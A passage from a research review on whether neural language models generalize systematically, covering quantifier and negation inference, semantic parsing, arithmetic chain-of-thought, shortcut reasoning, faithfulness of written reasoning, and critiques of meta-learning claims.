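A wrong yes-or-no answer gives little indication of what caused it. The model may have misread either sentence or lacked a fact about word meaning, and it gets half the answers right by guessing. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *SyGNS*, therefore had models translate single sentences into logical formulas, which one can compare with the correct formula piece by piece. For "Every wild cat escaped and ran", the correct formula is

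∀x((cat(x) ∧ wild(x)) → (escape(x) ∧ run(x))).

A GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, left out wild(x). A Transformer kept it but put it on the wrong side of the arrow:

∀x(cat(x) → wild(x) ∧ (escape(x) ∧ run(x))).

This means that every cat is wild, escaped and ran. The two networks made different errors that could have produced the same wrong label in an NLI test.

A formula also determines whether each word is in an upward or downward context. "Wild" is in a downward context in the correct formula and in an upward one in the Transformer's. On sentences with "every" or "all", the Transformer scored 94.9 out of 100 for identifying upward words and 73.4 for downward ones, and the GRU scored 90.9 and 40.7. Downward contexts were harder even in a task without inference.

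The split between training and test data resembles the one from 2020. The training data included all six quantifiers in plain sentences but combined only one of them with adjectives, adverbs and phrases like "or came". The test data combined the others with these modifiers. The group repeated the experiment in three notations: first-order logic; discourse representation structures, which list the parts of the meaning as clauses; and a variable-free notation, in which "All small cats chased Bob" becomes ALL AND CAT SMALL EXIST BOB CHASE. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the Transformer's output exactly matched the correct one.

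| Seen with modifiers | Tested on | First-order logic | Discourse structures | Variable-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | existential ("a") | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| "one" | numerals | 18.1 | 96.9 | 20.7 |
| "one" | universals | 8.3 | 2.2 | 17.7 |
| "two" | existentials | 34.0 | 84.5 | 10.5 |
| "two" | numeral ("three") | 99.9 | 97.4 | 80.9 |
| "two" | universals | 0.0 | 0.1 | 90.9 |
| "one", "two", "every" | "a", "three", "all" | 99.9–100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

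The 99.9% for "a" is less impressive than it looks, because "a small tiger ran" and "one small tiger ran" have the same formula in standard first-order logic, so the Transformer only had to treat the two words as synonyms. It rarely extended what it had learned about "one" to numerals or universals. After training on one quantifier of each type with modifiers, it made almost no errors, much as BERT in 2020 needed only one more upward and one more downward quantifier.

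After training with "two", the Transformer got none of the universal sentences right in first-order logic but 90.9% of them right in the variable-free notation. Yanaka and colleagues note that the variable-free strings for "all" and "two" differ in a single word, while the first-order formula for "all" needs an arrow. They conclude that models generalize better when the notation is simpler. The Transformer's scores support this only in part. It handled numerals much better in discourse structures than in the simpler variable-free notation, and it seldom generalized between "one" and "two" in the variable-free notation, although their strings are just as similar as those for "all" and "two".

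After training on sentences with at most one relative clause, the Transformer translated only 0.61% of sentences with two nested clauses into the correct first-order formula. (*SyGNS* calls this depth 2, but it corresponds to depth 3 in the 2020 paper.) BERT had done far better at that depth in the NLI test, but the comparison is unfair to the Transformer because one wrong symbol makes a whole formula wrong and guessing earns nothing. With partial credit for discourse structures, the Transformer scored 64.6%, mostly for clauses about the subject at the beginning of the sentence. Deeper sentences also need longer formulas, and length may have been a problem, as it was for Variš and Bojar's Transformers.

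In another experiment, the group removed the problem of length by training the models on sentences of every depth. The training sentences used "one", "two" and "every", and the test sentences replaced these with "a", "three" and "all". The Transformer got 96.6% of the first-order formulas right with one relative clause, 76.3% with two, 24.9% with three and 4.4% with four. Each further clause in the paper's examples adds one quantifier, and so another chance for error, but at a constant error rate per quantifier, accuracy would fall only to about 92% with four clauses. The Transformer could swap one quantifier for another of the same type in simple sentences, but mostly failed to do so in deeply nested ones. In 2020, BERT similarly failed on familiar quantifiers that it had not seen in embedded clauses.

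The group did not pretrain either network, because pretraining would have made it unclear whether an ability came from the training examples or from the pretraining text. The results therefore show what small networks with about 10 million parameters learn from thousands of examples, and a pretrained model might do better.

### Arithmetic and written steps

From 2023 on, Inui and coauthors including Keito Kudo and Yoichi Aoki asked similar questions about models that generate text. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a pretrained Transformer, to add with problems like "A=1+2, A=?" and to look up a variable with problems like "A=1, B=2, C=3, C=?". T5 got at least 99.5% of such problems right. On problems that combined the two skills, such as "A=1+2, B=2+3, C=4+5, C=?", it scored between 32.1% and 35.9%,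 depending on model size.

Much of this failure came from having to produce a number that appeared nowhere in the problem. When Kudo and colleagues replaced arithmetic with string operations, so that 12+34 became 1234, the largest model scored 86.9%. It could combine looking up a variable with copying digits from the input. The smallest model scored only 37.3% even with strings.

Kudo and colleagues found systematicity harder for T5 than productivity, the reverse of BERT's results on monotonicity. The reversal depends on what counts as a longer problem. T5 scored 100% when the number of equations rose from two to three, but the extra equation was irrelevant and the answer still took one addition. When the longer problems also required more reuse of earlier results, accuracy was between 57.0% and 61.7%. Those problems are more like nested clauses, where each level depends on another.

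Training T5 to write out its intermediate steps hardly helped with the combined problems (26.2% to 36.1%). In a companion paper, however, written steps made a great difference. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*, trained T5 on problems that took one to five equations to solve and tested it on problems that took up to twelve. They had it generate one step at a time and added each step to the input for the next. They also compared three orders of working:

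- With the shortest path, T5 wrote only the equations that the answer required, and got 77.7% of the twelve-equation problems right.
- With exhaustive chaining, it solved every equation it could until it reached the answer, and scored 98.3%.
- With backward chaining, it started from the question, traced which values it needed, then calculated them in order. It scored 99.5%.

Aoki and colleagues attribute the shortest path's lower score to T5 having to work out which equations mattered before it wrote anything. With the other two orders, T5 wrote this search out as part of the solution. The advantage of those orders disappeared when T5 had to write the entire solution at once. It then tended to produce solutions about as long as those in training, which were too short for the harder problems.

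The two papers are compatible because they tested different tasks. Aoki and colleagues trained T5 on complete multi-step problems and tested it on problems that needed more steps of the same procedure, while Kudo and colleagues trained it on separate skills and tested it on problems that combined them for the first time. Written steps helped with the longer problems but not with combining skills. Written steps are also relevant to the NLI results, since BERT had to judge a deeply nested sentence in one pass and could not write down the direction of each clause.

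### Shortcuts in the reasoning of larger models

Large language models can solve such problems from a few examples in the prompt, and their written solutions show which facts they use. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) examined this in PaLM 2, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now superseded. In one problem, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. Calculating how many Judy has requires Peggy's and Walter's numbers but not her mother's. A model that matches words might use her mother's number anyway because the question also contains the name "Judy".

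The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All four models used the sentence more often when it shared a name with the question than when it was random. GPT-4's rate rose from 21.1% of problems to 35.5%, and PaLM 2's from 18.4% to 57.9%. On artificial four-step problems, GPT-4 almost never used the irrelevant sentence in either case, and GPT-3.5 used it less often when the name matched.

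The main experiment tested whether such shortcuts depend on the distance to the answer. For each step of a five-step problem, the researchers added a tempting but irrelevant sentence. They gave each model the correct solution up to that point and recorded which sentence it used next. The models chose the irrelevant sentence more often when more steps remained, often in more than half of cases. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues infer that models can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and rely on shortcuts when the answer is further away. The evidence for the trend is thin because the analysis leaves out the first and last steps, so it compares only three distances.

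An irrelevant step is also not necessarily a mistake. Someone who works out how many apples Judy's mother has can still get the right number for Judy, and exhaustive chaining, which includes many such steps, made T5 more accurate in a 2023 test. The examples in the prompt showed the shortest solution, so the models failed to follow them, but the experiment measured this failure rather than wrong answers.

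### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

These studies infer a model's strategy from what it writes, which is risky if the model computes the answer before writing the reasoning. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested when models compute the answer. They used probes, small classifiers that try to read a value, such as an intermediate result, from a network's internal activity. The version published in 2026, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reports that the models computed the intermediate results and the answer while writing the steps, and had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem. The researchers conclude that the written chains can count as "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation".

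That conclusion is stronger than the one on a poster that Inui's RIKEN team presented in March 2025, where Inui (2025) summarized the same project as revealing "a complex relationship between internal reasoning and expressed reasoning steps". The later conclusion applies to controlled arithmetic, where each written step contains a value that researchers can probe for, but not to how the model chooses its steps. For example, a model may calculate the number of apples exactly as it writes, without writing that it picked Judy's mother because of a matching name.

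Inui treats this faithfulness as a central problem. He leads a project on AI systems that can explain their judgments, and in its 2024 annual report, *知識と推論に基づいて言語で説明できる AI システム*, he asks how to guarantee that a model's explanation reflects its internal reasoning. He addresses this by studying the mechanisms that produce the explanations, and cites the work on shortcuts as part of this effort. A 2026 poster under his name, Inui (2026), argues that safety, fairness and trustworthiness require understanding such mechanisms. It divides the task into finding out what single neurons do, what information a network's internal states contain, and which algorithms the network uses to reach an answer.

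Some of the team's work on internal states relates to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of systematicity, in which a system has to track who loves whom to distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John". The 2025 poster describes an experiment on a similar task, in which a language model has to connect "toy" and "box" in "the toy is in the box". The team found a part of the model's internal activity that represents things by their order in the text, and could change which things the model connected by changing that part. This may be one component of the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing, though controlling simple pairs is far from explaining nested sentences. The team also says on RIKEN AIP's page that it aims to design new architectures with "mechanistic guarantees", which would make it less dependent on interpreting models after training.

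## Replies from other researchers and how current models do

The strongest evidence against Inui and coauthors' pessimistic conclusion appeared the same year as their ACL paper. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether BERT can learn that "not" reverses an inference, then looked inside the network to see whether it follows a rule.

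### BERT and the word "not"

Their dataset, MoNLI, takes sentences from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, and replaces one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the other way round. In 1,202 of the 2,678 items, the replacement is in the scope of "not", and in the rest it isn't in the scope of any downward operator. All the replacement nouns also occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

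BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the items without negation and 2.2% on those with "not". It applied the fact that flowers are plants but did not account for the negation. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, barely changed the results, presumably because few of those examples depend on a downward inference.

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated items and tested it on the rest, which used different nouns. BERT scored 90.0% on word pairs it had never seen negated, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed (from 90.8% to 90.5%). A version of BERT without pretraining scored only 62.3%, so most of the knowledge about nouns probably came from pretraining.

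The items can be solved in three steps:

1. Find out which of the two nouns is more general.
2. Check whether the sentence contains "not".
3. If it does, reverse the relation found in step 1.

To see whether BERT works this way, the researchers looked for a place where it stores the result of step 1. BERT represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, at each of its 12 layers. At each layer, they considered the vectors of the two exchanged nouns and of the marker that opens the input, for a total of 36 locations. Probes could read the relation between the nouns at almost all of them, but a network may contain information that it never uses.

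They therefore swapped vectors between items. Suppose BERT is processing an item that changes "pugs" to "dogs", and the researchers replace one of its vectors with the corresponding one from an item that changes "trees" to "elms". If that vector holds the relation between the nouns, BERT's answer should flip, because "dogs" is more general than "pugs" but "elms" is more specific than "trees". The answer should stay the same if both items change in the same direction.

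Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising location, the hypothesis noun at the third layer, and made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of items. They searched for groups of items within which every swap had the effect the three steps predict. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If swaps affected answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 items would be below one hundred-millionth.

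This rules out chance, but a network can have structure without having this particular algorithm. The largest group contains less than 4% of the dataset and covers 13 of its 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues therefore claim only that BERT "partially embeds" the theory. They add that larger groups may exist, because they fully examined only one location and their search method doesn't guarantee finding the largest group.

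The three steps are also simpler than the sign rule. They check whether "not" is present, so in a sentence with two reversals they would reverse once and give the wrong answer. A network could therefore follow them perfectly and still fail on nested quantifiers. BERT seems to have made the mistake of reversing only once on MED, the 2019 test set, where training on HELP lowered its accuracy on doubly reversed items.

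### Known quantifiers with invented words

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Inui and coauthors. They combined known quantifiers with invented nouns and verbs. Any speaker of English can tell that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" without knowing what a blicket is. They trained four older kinds of network, none of them a Transformer, on an artificial language with ordinary quantifiers and negation. The training data had either 20 or 185 separate sets of nouns and verbs, so the networks saw each quantifier with many different words.

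The networks scored between 93% and 96% on new sentences made of known words. With invented words, they did worst on pairs like the one about blickets, in which exactly one sentence must be true. When both sentences had the same noun and verb, accuracy on such pairs ranged from 24% to 91% after training on 20 sets of words, and from 74% to 86% after training on 185.

Goodwin and colleagues also took pairs that a network had judged correctly and reversed the order of the sentences. Order makes no difference when exactly one of the two sentences is true, but the networks got only 57% to 67% of these reversed pairs right, or 66% to 84% with the larger training set. The training data did not contain all logical relations equally often, which may explain part of the weakness, but not why accuracy varied so much between sets of invented words that differed only in the words themselves.

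### What passing or failing a test shows

Geiger and colleagues consider even their own 90.0% result weak evidence that BERT computes relations between words, because "there is no formal relationship" between solving such a task and having a particular internal structure. Later results with MoNLI support their caution. In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on HELP. It then scored 96.5% on MoNLI's test items but only 77.4% on MED, which has many more kinds of operator. The MoNLI score alone could easily have led a researcher to conclude that RoBERTa had mastered downward inference.

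A single clear error refutes the claim that a model always applies a rule, but no finite number of correct answers can prove it. In 2020, BERT's performance collapsed when an adverb opened the sentence, which shows that it could not apply what it had learned to every sentence.

The result from Inui and coauthors does not show that BERT had no rule at all. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may have systematic internal representations without behaving systematically. They compare such a model to a child who knows that hidden objects continue to exist but fails a test of this because of distraction. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues could read the variables underlying a task from a Transformer's activity, but when given new combinations, the Transformer did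 not use those variables and failed.

Models can also fail because of how a test is designed. The same models did much better on COGS, a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas, after other researchers removed irrelevant symbols and made similar changes that left the meanings intact.

The significance of a failure also depends on how far the test departs from the training data. Vegner and colleagues use a scale proposed by Hadley in 1994. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations in which every word is in a position where it has occurred before, and strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions. BERT's 100% on new combinations of quantifier and replacement required little more than weak systematicity, so it does not contradict the near-chance score on new quantifiers in embedded clauses, which is partly a failure of strong systematicity.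 Simple sentences in the 2020 grammar have no objects, so a model that had seen "few" only in these had never seen it in an object, as in "which chased few dogs". According to Hadley, people handle words in new positions easily, so BERT still compares unfavourably with people.

### Two remedies from 2021

Rozanova and colleagues tried to teach models explicitly about the direction of a context. They replaced a phrase in HELP's sentences with "x", as in "There is no time for x", and trained models to classify the position as upward or downward before training them on HELP's inferences. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, built the rule into the system instead. NeuralLog marks the direction of each word using a parser and fixed rules, then searches for a series of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. It may delete a modifier in an upward context and insert one in a downward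 context, and it uses a neural network to check whether two differently worded phrases mean the same thing. The table shows percentage accuracy on MED.

| System | Upward | Downward | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (SNLI), then HELP | 43.4 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| BERT (SNLI), then direction task and HELP | 32.6 | 87.1 | 66.2 |
| RoBERTa (MultiNLI) | 82.1 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa (MultiNLI), then HELP | 64.5 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
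| RoBERTa (MultiNLI), then direction task and HELP | 65.2 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| NeuralLog | 91.4 | 93.9 | 93.4 |

Training BERT to classify direction raised its overall score by six points, but it improved only on downward inferences and got worse on upward ones. The BERT figures may also be unreliable, because before any training on HELP, Rozanova and colleagues' BERT scored about 41% on SNLI, the dataset it was supposed to have learned, while Geiger and colleagues' BERT scored 90.8%. RoBERTa's figures look more reliable. It learned to classify directions almost perfectly on sentences from HELP, scoring above 97 out of 100, but this made no real difference to how well it drew inferences.

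NeuralLog scored 93.4% on MED, which shows that the sign rule, with a dictionary and a decent parser, is enough to solve most of the dataset. Programmers supplied the rule, so the result doesn't show whether a network can learn it. NeuralLog also depends on its parser, and Chen and colleagues traced many of the system's errors on another dataset to wrong parses.

### Learning to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023) made a more ambitious claim in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, saying they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a network specifically for compositional skill. They trained a Transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. In each, some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the preceding disc three times. The network receives a few phrases with their meanings and has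 to work out the meaning of a new phrase. In the main test, this phrase combines the operations with a colour word that appeared only on its own in the examples.

Two groups have since re-examined the trained network. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stands for what. Memory could therefore explain much of the network's success. The network answered between 41% and 54% of the questions correctly in the three languages where it did worst.

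In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) generated 100 new phrases in Lake and Baroni's main test language. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. On one phrase, accuracy was 16% when yellow was the colour seen only on its own and 62% when green was. The network had trained on operations that produce between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to produce one or nine copies of a disc. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without operations that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn those either, although its training still included operations that produce three and five.

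The last result is hard to reconcile with a general ability to learn rules, and it resembles BERT's failure on sentences shallower than those in its training. Some of the other errors are more excusable, because certain phrases can be parsed in two ways and the network sometimes used the unintended parse. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

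A further objection is that Lake and Baroni would have to show why their training guarantees systematicity, not just that it occurs. No test score could show this. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but asked why minds always do. A language with only four sentences, built from two names and one verb, could be stored as a complete list, but nothing about a list explains why it should be complete. This is a requirement for theories of the mind, and someone who only wants to know whether a model will reason correctly can reasonably set it aside.

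### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2020 splits, or of MED, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether such models change their inferences when "a few" replaces "few", which BERT failed to do in 2019. The closest work is *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which is about how models use quantifiers to describe images. Models trained to follow instructions did best on "a few", but in general the models did not use quantifiers the way people do.

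Rerunning the 2020 experiment on a current model would produce results that are difficult to interpret. The original design works because the experimenters knew which combinations were missing from the fine-tuning data, and BERT's pretraining had not taught it the task. A current model is trained on a large part of the internet, probably including nested quantifiers of every kind, logic textbooks and the 2020 paper itself. A high score could come from a rule or from similar examples in the training data, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can check. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. However, experiments on those models would test an architecture, not the systems that people use. Using very deeply nested sentences with invented nouns would reduce the problem, since the training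 data is unlikely to contain close equivalents, and a low score would be informative whatever the training data contained.

Yanaka has returned to the subject with Yamamoto. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), they gave two small language models ten solved examples and asked them to identify the part of a new sentence that a negation affects. They met the same obstacle of not knowing what text the models had been trained on, so they relaxed the definition of systematicity and required only that the test sentences differ from the examples in the prompt. The newer model, Qwen3-4B, was right 76.0% of the time when copying out the affected words, 69.8% when putting brackets around them, 32.6% when giving only the last of them, and never when marking every word with a 0 or a 1.

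A model that has identified the affected words should be able to name the last one. But the prompts contained no instructions, so the model had to guess the task from the examples, and some of its errors may come from guessing wrong. Qwen3-4B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of how those models would do.

Other recent studies disagree about how well language models recombine what they have learned. In *CompoST* (2025), models that translated questions into database queries did poorly on new combinations of parts they had been shown, and fine-tuning helped less than one would expect of a systematic learner. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) contrasts this result with a 2023 study by Drozdov and colleagues, whose models did very well on COGS and a similar test when prompted to break each problem into smaller ones first. That fits the results of Aoki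 and colleagues, whose T5 could solve longer problems when it wrote out every step. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reports that models recombine words better when those words appear in more varied contexts in training.

### Correct answers, stable answers and internal rules

The 2020 scores do not measure what models can do now. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored about 22% on a subset of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while the average team of human mathematicians scored about 19%. Hard mathematics problems often contain nested quantifiers and negations, and a system that handled these as BERT did in 2020 could hardly have solved so many.

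Lean checks a proof regardless of how the model found it, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if the model is unreliable. Passing does not show that the model's next answer will be correct, and Lean cannot check reasoning in ordinary English that nobody has translated into formal logic.

Recent models are weaker at keeping their answers correct when the wording or the task changes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models released since late 2024 write and check proofs in a very simple notation. Despite its score on FrontierMath, o4-mini consistently placed in the bottom half. Among the three models they compare on one basic proof-writing task, scores ranged from 35% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When writing proofs, the models often failed to apply knowledge they had, including steps that they rejected as faulty when shown them on their own. Even the best models did this, including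 on tasks where they scored well.

Such tests compare a model's answers with each other, so researchers can use them without knowing anything about its pretraining. Several tests by Inui and coauthors work the same way. Researchers can still replace "few" with "a few", or put "near the shore" in front of both sentences, and see whether the answers change exactly when they should.

Researchers need methods like those of Geiger and colleagues to find out whether a rule inside the model produces its answers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a wide range of networks represent structured information in roughly the way Paul Smolensky proposed in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In his scheme, the network combines a vector for each item with a vector for its role, such as "girl" with "the one who is loved", and adds up the results. This would give networks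 the kind of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they lacked, but the paper finds that networks implement such symbol systems only approximately.

Yanaka and Yamamoto's results on negation are similarly mixed. They extracted vectors that summarize a task from a model's activity while it read solved examples, then inserted them when it had no examples. This restored 80% to 90% of the answers that the model had got right with examples when the task was to find the negation word, but between none and half when the task was to find the words that the negation affects. Monotonicity depends on this second ability, since a phrase's direction depends on which operators apply to it. Yanaka and Yamamoto propose extending their method to monotonicity, which would connect the 2020 tests to the study of what happens inside current models.
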